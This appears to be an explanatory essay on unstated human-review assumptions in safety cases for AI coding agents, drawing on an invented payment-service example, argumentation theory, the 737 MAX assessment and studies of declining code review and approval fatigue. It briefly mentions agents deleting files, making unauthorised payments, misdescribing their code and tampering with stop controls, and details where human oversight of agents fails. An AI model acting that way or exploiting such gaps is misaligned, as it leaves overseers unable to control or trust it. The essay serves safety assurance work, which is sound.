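# Finding the unstated assumption of human review in safety arguments for AI agents

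## Safety arguments for AI agents and where human review enters them

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use and setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the argument is about safety. In many safety-critical industries, writing and reviewing a safety case is part of approving a system, and AI developers and government AI safety institutes have become interested in the practice. A safety case for an AI agent, which is software that takes actions as well as answering questions, often depends on a person checking what the agent does, though the author may never state this assumption.

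### What an assurance case contains

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021), the reference document for one way of drawing these arguments, defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", supported by evidence, that a system, service or organisation will work as intended in a particular application and environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context". A case therefore covers the system only in the setting its author described, which includes the people who work around it.

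A claim is a statement that can be true or false; the Working Group's example is "System X can tolerate single component failures". Evidence is a record that bears on a claim, such as a test report or an incident log. An inference is the step from evidence or supporting claims to the claim above them. An author who places two claims beneath a third asserts that the truth of the two is enough to establish the third. A full argument is a hierarchy of such steps, with one overall claim at the top and evidence at the bottom.

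Evidence and inference can fail separately. A test report may be accurate and still not support the claim it is cited for, because it describes a different version of the system or a different way of using it. Someone who checks only that the report exists and is genuine will miss this mismatch.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence for AI systems into groups that include behavioural tests, comparisons with human or system baselines, structured expert judgement, and studies of a model's internal mechanisms. Evidence about the people who supervise the system can matter just as much, as the payment example below shows.

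The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group expects developers, engineers, independent assessors and certification authorities as readers. It also warns that setting an argument out in its notation does not make the argument true. The author shows the basis for the claim, and the reader decides whether to believe it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that AI developers have so far written safety cases about their own models, which invites confirmation bias and conflicts of interest. For the paper, six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on one published case, in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research.

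Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that readers could once treat a well-formed safety case as decent evidence that its writers understood the system. Time pressure weakens that evidence, and so does drafting with AI, because a generated case can look coherent without anyone having thought it through.

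### Agents and their actions

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that its outputs take effect as actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes agents as systems that plan and act autonomously to accomplish complex goals, and lists their capabilities as perception, planning, memory and execution. A plain chatbot lacks execution, so its mistakes have no effect until somebody acts on them.

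To use a tool, the model produces text that names the tool and the values to pass to it. A surrounding program, often called the scaffold, reads that text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which uses it to produce its next output. Each round is a tool call, and an agent may make hundreds in one task.

"An action" can therefore mean things with quite different consequences. Some tool calls only read a file, while others change something. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists agents silently editing or deleting files, making unauthorised financial transactions and exposing private data. For a coding agent, the action that matters is usually a code change. The agent edits files and proposes the change, which must then be merged into the shared codebase and released to customers before it can hurt anyone. A payment has no such stages,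 so once the agent sends the money, the only remedy is to get it back.

Whether a person can check an agent's action before it takes effect depends on the action. An engineer can read a proposed code change before it is merged, but a payment can be reviewed only if somebody builds in a pause. It also matters what the person reviews. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the tool calls that carry it out.

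### Three forms of human review

People use "human in the loop" to describe several arrangements that protect against different things. The three that matter here are approval before an action, monitoring with the power to intervene, and inspection afterwards.

Under approval, the agent stops and waits for a person to allow an action. The *Singapore Consensus* report says that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked its user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. Software from the company LangChain lets a person approve, edit or reject individual tool calls. Approval is the strongest of the three in theory, because the action doesn't go ahead if the person does nothing, but it is also the slowest. It works less well when there are many requests. In submissions to a US government consultation on agent security, Anthropic and Perplexity both described approval fatigue,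 in which people get used to the prompts and start to accept them without looking.

Having a person watch the agent reverses the default, because the agent continues unless somebody stops it. A lapse of attention therefore lets the action through. Operator also had a watch mode, which required the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. The watcher must notice a bad action and have a working way to stop it in time to prevent the damage. Noticing is hard because the watcher needs some signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes. The same work cites older research on automation for the claim that vigilance decays.

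Inspection after an agent has acted relies on records. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports a study in which tutors read transcripts of students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. Such inspectors can correct the system and sometimes undo what it did, but they cannot prevent harm already done. Inspection may come early enough if an action does its damage slowly or a release is still some days off, but it will come too late for a payment outage that begins within minutes of a release.

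Writers on oversight draw these distinctions differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The last role overlaps with inspection but looks at totals, so it tends to catch harm to an individual late. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* follows a stricter taxonomy by Baum and Laux, in which a person whose approval the process requires is part of the process, and oversight belongs to someone outside it who can correct it. An approver who passes everything as routine provides no oversight. The Singapore report, by contrast, counts approval checkpoints as a form of human oversight.

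For a safety argument, the label matters less than whether each action would have gone ahead if the person had done nothing. Only a requirement for approval would have stopped it, so an argument that relies on either of the other two also needs a reason to think the person would have acted in time.

Organisations also move from one form of human review to another, usually on purpose. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treated approval as the current default, and many expected to shift towards monitoring as their confidence grew. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, looked forward to seeing "how we can incrementally release the human". The Singapore report similarly recommends graduated autonomy, with approval requirements relaxed for agents that have proved reliable. A company can therefore withdraw the human check for good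 reasons, with the agent performing well, while its safety argument still depends on that check.

### The payment service

The following example and its numbers are invented. Before letting a coding agent change the code of its payment service, a company writes a short safety case with three claims.

- G1: The agent's changes will not cause a serious outage.
- G2: Few of the agent's changes have serious defects. The evidence is a test in which 2% of them did.
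- G3: Defective changes are caught before release. The evidence is the company's own record from years in which two engineers read every change.

G2 and G3 support the overall claim, G1. If few changes are defective, and the defective ones never reach customers, a serious outage looks unlikely. This argument is reasonable at the time of writing. The agent proposes about 40 changes a day, and two engineers read each one before it can be merged, for a total of about 80 readings a day.

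The agent does well, and the company gives it more to do. Within months it produces 400 changes a day. Having two people read each change would now take 800 readings a day, and the engineers have other work, so the company lets the agent merge its own changes.

Suppose an assessor now opens the safety case. The wording of G1 is unchanged, the test result behind G2 is still 2%, and the record behind G3 is genuine and unaltered. Every claim has its evidence attached, so the assessor will find no missing documents.

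Yet G3 has lost its support. The record shows what happened to defective changes when two engineers read every change. It applies to today's changes only if people keep reading them, and the case doesn't include that claim. The phrase "are caught" in G3 makes this gap easier to miss because it leaves out who does the catching. At the same 2% rate, the agent now produces about eight seriously defective changes a day, up from fewer than one.

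The safety case contains no evidence about how well the company's automated tests work on their own, so it gives a reader no reason to believe G3, and the argument for G1 fails without G3. G3 may still be true. The tests may stop many defects, and the service may run for a year without trouble.

Letting the agent merge its own work removed human review at the company. The rise in volume would have done harm even if the company had kept its rule that two engineers approve each change. The engineers would have had ten times as many changes to review, and approvals could have kept appearing in the log long after anyone was reading the changes carefully. Mitchell and colleagues make the general point that having an overseer present does not guarantee reliable oversight.

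Barrett and colleagues developed a more elaborate fictional case about RobotCorp, a maker of robots that share a workspace with people, which wants a coding agent to write its product code. The team playing RobotCorp's safety engineers started from DeepMind's published case, which assumed that the oversight a company has in place for human employees would work well enough on an AI system. Because this assumption had its own entry in the written case, the team could examine it. They found no measurement that bore on it, so they withdrew it. They replaced it with a testable claim that the company's checks would stop a set proportion of deliberately planted harmful changes before merge. The case is still a draft, and the evidence for the new claim has yet to be gathered.

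The same team tied the agent's right to merge to a particular model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not merge it until the company has repeated its validation. At the payment company, such a rule would have required new validation when the agent gained permission to merge. It would not have applied to the growth from 40 changes to 400, because the model, scaffold and permissions stayed the same. RobotCorp's draft deals with volume elsewhere, by sending every change through its checks and by planning a trial to test whether reviewers catch fewer faults as they work through more changes.

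RobotCorp's engineers could withdraw their assumption because it was stated. The payment company's conclusion depends on an assumption that the text omits, so its engineers first have to find it. Assurance engineers have three established techniques that could help.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing an argument as a diagram, with a separate symbol for statements the author deliberately leaves unsupported. To use GSN well on G3, the author has to work out what must be true for the old record to count as evidence, and then state beside G3 that it assumes two engineers read every change before merge.

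In eliminative argumentation, the author lists reasons why each claim, or the step leading to it, might fail, and tries to rule them out one at a time. Engineers call these reasons defeaters. For example, "Nobody reads the changes any more" is a defeater for the step from the record to G3, and the company would need to answer it before relying on G3.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the organisation rather than the wording of the argument. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, which actions each controller can take, and what information it gets back. In the company's first arrangement, two engineers sit between the agent and the live service and can block a merge. After the change in permissions, the redrawn diagram has no line from any engineer to the merge.

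## What makes a premise hidden, and which hidden premises matter

A hidden premise is a proposition that an argument needs for its conclusion to follow but that nobody has stated. The payment company supports G3, "Defective changes are caught before release", with a record from years in which two engineers read every change. A reader can get from that record to G3 only by adding something the company left out. Call it H:

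- H: Before any change enters the shared codebase, two engineers read it, and they can block it.

### Enthymemes and warrants

An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme. For example, "It's Sunday, so the shop will be shut" omits the premise that the shop shuts on Sundays. Most ordinary reasoning leaves premises unstated in this way. Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, observes that outside careful philosophy and mathematics most arguments are deductively invalid, meaning that their premises could be true and their conclusion false.

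A common explanation is that people leave out what is common knowledge. Hitchcock's *The problem of missing premisses* traces this explanation from Aristotle to Quine, and it fits the payment company well. When the company wrote its safety case, the likely readers all knew that two engineers checked each change, and saying so would have seemed pedantic. The omission became a problem once the practice changed and outsiders began to rely on the document.

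The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the same gap in other terms in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He divided an argument into data, the facts it starts from; a claim, the conclusion it reaches; and a warrant, the rule that permits the step from data to claim. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) takes an example from his work in which the warrant is roughly that if a child is in a certain class, you may conclude that the child has been vaccinated. For G3, the data are the company's record, and the warrant would be something like "If our process caught defects in those years, you may conclude that it catches them now."

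Put that way, the warrant seems to apply indefinitely. Toulmin's layout also includes backing, which is whatever justifies using the warrant, and rebuttals, which are the circumstances in which it doesn't apply. The obvious rebuttal here is "unless the engineers have stopped reading the changes".

Philosophers disagree about whether the missing item is a premise or a rule (Toulmin's "warrant"), and *Toulmin's Warrants* argues that people who adopted his scheme have often distorted this part of it. An assessor can use both ideas by asking whether H is true as a premise and where it applies as a rule, since a rule learned under one way of working may not carry over to another.

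The chapter *The Problem of Missing Premises* warns against treating every unstated assumption as an unstated premise.

*The Problem of Missing Premises* points out that many assumptions an argument needs do not fill a gap in the inference. For example, G2 depends on the testers having recorded the results of the defect test honestly. If they didn't, the evidence is worthless, but the step from evidence to claim is unchanged. H does fill a gap, because without it even an honest record fails to support G3.

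### Unstated, unsupported, outdated and false

An assessor who complains that a safety case "just assumes human review" could mean that nobody wrote the premise down, that nobody gave evidence for it, that the evidence is old, or that the premise is untrue. The company would have to do different work in each case.

| Condition of H | What the assessor would find | What the company would need to do |
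|---|---|---|
| Unstated | No sentence about who reads changes | Write H down |
| Stated but unsupported | H in the text, with nothing cited for it | Gather evidence, such as records of who read what and for how long |
| Supported by outdated evidence | Review records from before the agent could merge its own changes | Gather new records |
| False | An agent that merges changes nobody has read | Restore the review, or support G3 some other way |

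These conditions can combine. H was never stated, and it was true when the company wrote its case but false a few months later, although nobody had changed the document. RobotCorp's engineers withdrew an assumption that was stated but that no measurement supported. Writing H down fixes only the problem in the top row of the table, but it makes the others much easier to notice.

### Denying the premise

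A reader can check whether an argument depends on a candidate premise by denying the premise, keeping everything else the same, and asking whether the conclusion still follows. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), written at the research organisation RAND for the US Army, applied nearly the same test to plans. It counted an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organisation's operations or plans.

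One assumption behind the Army's future doctrine was that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations. This assumption failed the test, even though the Army had spent a great deal of money preparing to do so, because its operations would stay the same if it fought alone. The doctrine also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and it would have been in serious trouble if they were not.

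For a safety argument, the thing to watch is the conclusion. Denying H turns the support for G3 into this:

- In past years, while two engineers read every change, the company caught its defective changes.
- Today no engineer reads the changes before they enter the codebase.
- Therefore the company catches defective changes before release.

The conclusion no longer follows. By contrast, if we deny a premise such as "The two engineers work in the same building", the record supports G3 just as well.

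A denial of H is more useful if it describes a failure that could really happen. A single unread change would make H strictly false, but it would hardly trouble anyone. If the engineers instead kept to their old total of 80 readings a day, they could give two readings each to only 40 of the 400 changes. About seven of the roughly eight seriously defective changes the agent produces each day would then go unread.

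The test measures how much one particular argument depends on a premise. If the company's safety case had good evidence about its automated tests, denying H might weaken the case much less. The test also doesn't supply candidate premises, so somebody has to think of them first. An easy one to miss is that engineers spot faults in the agent's code as reliably as in code written by colleagues. The company's record comes from before the agent arrived, so G3 depended on this premise from the first day, when H was still true.

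### The objection that unstated premises never run out

If a safety case has to state everything it depends on, nobody could finish writing one. Lewis Carroll gave the classic form of this worry in 1895. In Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two statements:

- A: If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to the same third thing.

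The Tortoise does not accept Z, that the two sides are equal. Achilles asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it down, but still does not accept Z, because he hasn't yet granted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later, Achilles has written about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that Carroll's piece received no published reply in his lifetime and is now considered a classic in the philosophy of logic.

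A determined sceptic could do the same to G3. Once the company adds H, the sceptic asks for "If the record is accurate and H is true, the company catches defective changes", then for a further conditional covering that one, and so on. Toulmin's account can avoid this regress because it treats a warrant as a licence to draw a conclusion, which needn't be listed as a premise. In any case, an assessor can safely ignore these extra conditionals because they add no information about the payment service.

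The problem is also practical, because G3 also depends on the power staying on, the engineers being able to read, and nobody having forged the merge log. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book that developed the Army method further, Dewar accepts that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them unstated. Most are harmless, because either the plan doesn't rest on them or they are very unlikely to fail. The ones to find are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

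*Managing assumptions in climate risk assessments using assumption-based planning* (Eisinger, Hafver and colleagues, 2025) gives the book's definitions of load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would require the organisation to change its plans substantially. It is vulnerable if a plausible event would make it fail while the plan is in force. In a safety argument, an assumption is load-bearing if its failure would leave the conclusion unsupported. The negation test checks for this.

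H meets both definitions. G3 has no support without it, and it stopped being true just because the agent worked well and was given more to do. The company can leave out the premise that the sun will rise, which is load-bearing but safe, and the premise about the shared building, which could easily change without affecting the argument.

An assumption's vulnerability also depends on how long the argument has to hold. Dewar and colleagues point out that without a time horizon every assumption is vulnerable. The payment company never said how long its safety case was valid, so the people who wrote it had no particular reason to ask whether H would remain true through the year.

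Eisinger and colleagues tried the method on a published study of flood risk in Bergen, Norway. They found 23 assumptions, rated 10 as low risk, 7 as medium and 6 as high, and proposed follow-up for the 13 rated medium or high. One high-risk assumption was that the responsible bodies would carry out climate adaptation adequately. The team had no access to the underlying flood models, so they couldn't work out how much the results would change if an assumption failed. Their ratings reflect how well founded each assumption was, which is closer to vulnerability than to load.

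I think the reply to the regress is sound

Dewar's method leaves a lot to somebody's judgement of what is plausible. Dewar's book opens with US officers in 1940 who dismissed out of hand the idea of a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii. People who have taken something for granted for years find it hard to imagine it failing. The Army project gives this some slight support. Dewar and colleagues identified 23 assumptions behind the doctrine, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. Among the examples they printed, only the implicit ones arguably passed their test of importance.

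### Where a human-review premise goes unstated

The assumption of human review is easy to miss in the wording of the top claim. G1 is about "the agent's changes", which could mean everything the agent proposes or only the changes that survive review. While the engineers were reading every change, a reader could comfortably assume the second meaning. Once the agent merges its own work, the two meanings coincide, and G1 becomes a much stronger claim even though its wording hasn't changed.

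The description of the setting can also contain the premise. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) examines the elements of safety arguments that point to background material. Suppose the payment company's case refers to "the change process in the engineering handbook", and the handbook requires two reviewers. The reference might only identify the process or tell readers where to look it up. It might also be a claim that the company works as the handbook describes, and only then does it give an assessor something to check.

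Graydon shows that in one style of safety argument such references serve as implicit premises throughout the part of the argument beneath them. In one example, the argument for an insulin pump refers to the pump's design documents. Those documents describe the pump in use only if patients don't alter it, so the reference brings in a premise about how patients behave. The supporting argument for that premise cites patients' general responsibility and the lack of reports of tampering.

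In G3, the hidden premise is in the inference from a record of the past to a claim about the present. A hidden premise can also lie further back, in how the evidence was produced. Suppose that after six months the company adds to its case that there have been no serious outages since the agent started work. If two engineers were reading every change during those months, this is evidence about the agent and the engineers together, and it can't show how the agent would do alone. It is also the sort of result that persuades a company to drop the review.

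Finally, custom can hide a premise. Dewar describes organisations that forget the assumptions behind a successful plan because these have become part of standard procedures and culture, where they can become impossible to challenge. Perhaps one of the payment company's engineers always runs a change on her own machine before approving it. No policy requires this, so an assessor who reads only documents will not find it, and whoever wrote the safety case may never have heard of it. Yet her habit could be the reason many of the defects in the record were caught.

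### Fallacies in real safety arguments

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in safety arguments from industry. They gathered eight public examples and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. These concerned a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, a radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay in Switzerland, and a preliminary study of air traffic management across European airspace. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, noted any reasoning that seemed bad to them, and then agreed on a combined list.

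| Safety argument | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay waste store | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 |

That makes 45 fallacies, only eight of which both reviewers had marked. Part of the difference arose because reviewer A stopped flagging one repeated inference after the first few instances, while B flagged them all. They also disagreed in substance. In the vertical separation case, each found two instances of ambiguous language, but neither of A's matched either of B's.

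The study counted fallacies but had no category for hidden premises. The closest category was "omission of key evidence", with one, two and two instances in the three arguments. The most common fault in the vertical separation case, with 16 instances, was evidence that didn't support the claim above it. For example, one claim was that there was sufficient evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements was relevant to validity, and the others established that parts of the training programme had been specified. A reader who accepts this step is assuming that a specified programme is a valid one, which is a hidden premise about how people will perform.

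Whether a reviewer calls a missing premise a fallacy or an omission depends partly on how willing they are to supply it. *The Problem of Missing Premises* notes that readers who are reluctant to add premises will find many fallacies in everyday argument. An assessor who adds them readily will find fewer, and may approve a safety case that relies on premises only the assessor supplied.

Three arguments, two of them preliminary, are too few to show how common such faults are. The reviewers were also testing their own hypothesis that fallacies were prevalent, and they judged the reasoning without assessing whether the systems were safe. The low overlap between their findings is still a reason not to rely on one careful reader. The team later built a taxonomy of 33 fallacies for reviewers to check against, and planned controlled trials to test whether it helped.

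### The pilot response in the Boeing 737 MAX assessment

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report on what Boeing had assumed about pilots when it assessed MCAS. The report is based on preliminary accident information, and the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in an NTSB press release that it did not analyse the pilots' actions.

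Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it shouldn't. It rated this hazard "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and the rating determined how demanding the safety requirements for the system would be. Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on assumptions about the crew, including these four:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted input and could counter it with the normal flight controls, without a special procedure.
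- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot would act immediately to relieve the increased forces on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions were not secret. Boeing used them for all its models, and they were consistent with rules and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. One FAA document stated outright that the pilot would take immediate action.

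Boeing also tested the pilots' response in an engineering simulator. Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, so pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. It did not simulate the faults that might trigger MCAS. In 2016, after Boeing decided to revise MCAS, pilots evaluated the hazard in the simulator again, and its rating stayed the same.

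On the accident flights, a false reading from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air triggered MCAS. It also set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook, as it does when an aircraft is close to stalling, and alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings, while MCAS pushed the nose down again a few seconds after each correction. On the Lion Air flight, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes.

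A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down inputs they noticed the pattern, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The response Boeing expected was therefore possible, though it didn't come at once. The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and none of the responses matched the assumptions behind the hazard rating.

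The rating thus depended on the four assumptions, which were stated and had some support from the simulator sessions. But those assumptions relied on a premise that the assessment didn't examine, that pilots would face the stabiliser's movement by itself, without many other warnings. Without that premise, the simulator results don't support the rating, because the sessions never covered the situation in which pilots would need to act.

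Writing the assumption down hadn't prompted anyone to look for this gap. The NTSB observed that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond correctly, but didn't clearly explain how to account for multiple alerts. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no methods existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. Among its seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop sound methods for validating assumptions about pilots and to require Boeing to consider every alert that might accompany such a failure.

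The payment company could repeat the mistake after adding H to its safety case. Suppose it plants ten faulty changes in a quiet week and its engineers find nine. That result is encouraging for quiet weeks, but the company would learn little from it about how the same engineers would do with 400 changes a day, while alarms come in from the live service and colleagues wait for a release. The company would need to run its trial under those conditions and decide beforehand what counts as reading a change.

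## What the claim that a person reviews the action has to mean

If the payment company adds H to its safety case, an assessor can then check whether it is true. Under H, two engineers read every change before it enters the shared codebase, and they can block it. H specifies which changes the engineers read, when they read them and what power they have, but not how well they understand the code, how long they spend on it or whether they form their own view. The company could therefore comply fully with H and still catch very few defects.

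Human review supports a claim like G3 only if seven conditions hold. In each invented case below, one condition fails at the payment company while the other six hold.

| Condition | A case where only this condition fails |
|---|---|
| Coverage: every relevant change reaches a reviewer | The agent may merge changes to documentation by itself, and one of them also alters a settings file that the live service reads |
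| Timing: the review comes before the change takes effect | An engineer reads the change carefully and rejects it, an hour after its release |
| Visibility: the reviewer sees what matters | The review page hides files that a tool generated, and the fault is in one of them |
| Understanding: the reviewer understands what they see | The engineer reads every line but doesn't know that the bank resends a request after two seconds, so she misses that some customers will pay twice |
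| Attention: the reviewer has enough time and attention | An engineer who would find the fault in 15 minutes has two |
| Refusal: the reviewer may refuse, and does | The engineer finds the fault but approves the change because a release is due |
| Independence: the reviewer judges independently of the agent | The engineer suspects a fault, asks the agent about it and accepts its wrong answer |

Any one of these failures lets the defect through, so strong evidence for six conditions can't make up for missing evidence on the seventh. The company would also need to check the conditions in different ways. Its merge log shows which changes had a reviewer and when, and its permission settings show who can block a merge. Neither records the reviewer's understanding or attention, so the company would have to measure those with something like planted faulty changes, as RobotCorp's engineers proposed.

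### Which changes reach a reviewer, and when

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output of code changes within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that its author submits for others to review and merge. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, and there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as large, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests on average.

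The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. If the 89% describes early 2025, people were reviewing more than twice as many pull requests by the end, yet the number that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold. These figures come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so other firms may see a smaller shift.

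The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI repositories from 224 organisations, and counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it. The share reviewed stayed near 80% for pull requests with no sign of AI authorship. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for contributors whose work shows heavy signs of automation, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30%.

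In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agent-written pull requests had some recorded review, but for 58% of those the only reviewers were AI tools. That leaves about 30% of all the pull requests with a recorded review by a person. Some maintainers may read a change without commenting on it, so the share that a person read could be higher.

Individual users' settings can also reduce coverage, and a company's written policy won't show this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a long time asked its user by default before running commands or editing files. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5%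 of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. An assessor at the payment company would need to check the engineers' own settings as well as the handbook.

Experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. But not every interruption is a safety check. In 17% of cases, the person stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

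A person watching an agent can stop a harmful action only if there is time to act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of ways people and agents fail to work together, has a category for failures that a person can see but has no real chance to stop. That time can be short even with ordinary software. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites this accident against DeepMind's comparison of AI oversight with the oversight of employees.

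### What reviewers see and understand

A reviewer usually starts from a pull request's description, and an agent that wrote the code has often written the description too. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) raises the concern that such descriptions can misstate what the code does. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally matched their code closely in meaning, so gross mismatches seem uncommon. But an overall similarity score is unlikely to show that a description covers 60 lines correctly and omits one important line.

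Reviewing only the finished code may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its outputs alone and need to supervise it while it works. Someone who approves an agent's actions one at a time can still miss a violation, because steps that are each allowed may together do something forbidden.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions, using one of four screens. The plainest screen left out the relevant policy, the earlier steps and the values the agent was passing to its tools. Two of the other screens contained identical facts, but one listed them chronologically and the other organised them around their combined consequence. The payment company could use this design to find out whether its reviewers miss faults because the review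 page omits information they need or because they can't pick that information out.

A reviewer can check the wrong thing even when all the information is on the screen. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants tested the agents' work and looked at the results, but they didn't make the check that would have revealed a hidden fault, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal.

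*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem from three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who read the standard log of its steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. The payment company therefore shouldn't accept its engineers' confidence as evidence that they understand the changes they approve.

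This condition may also become harder to meet over time. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains that automation leaves people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails, while depriving them of the daily practice that would prepare them for either job. Engineers who no longer write payment code may get worse at reviewing it.

### Attention and refusal

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the human reviews that remained were also less likely to include a comment. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. Reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without a comment throughout, so there were far more silent approvals as the total grew. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month both before and after, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. These figures suggest that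 there is a limit to how much a reviewer can comment. They can't prove inattention, because a reviewer may read a pull request carefully and still approve it silently.

The pattern is more extreme for approval prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of them. That rate means less than it seems to, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

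Anthropic also measured attention more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

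The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the result to support making "auto mode" the default. In that mode, an AI classifier decides which actions to allow, and it blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and an AI model graded the harm.

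A reviewer who notices a fault must also be able to stop the action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* lists a separate failure in which a person recognises the problem and tries to stop the agent or take over, but doesn't regain control. The Singapore Consensus report recommends that developers put stop controls where the agent can't tamper with them. For code changes, a rule that blocks a merge until an engineer approves it serves this purpose, provided the agent can't edit the rule.

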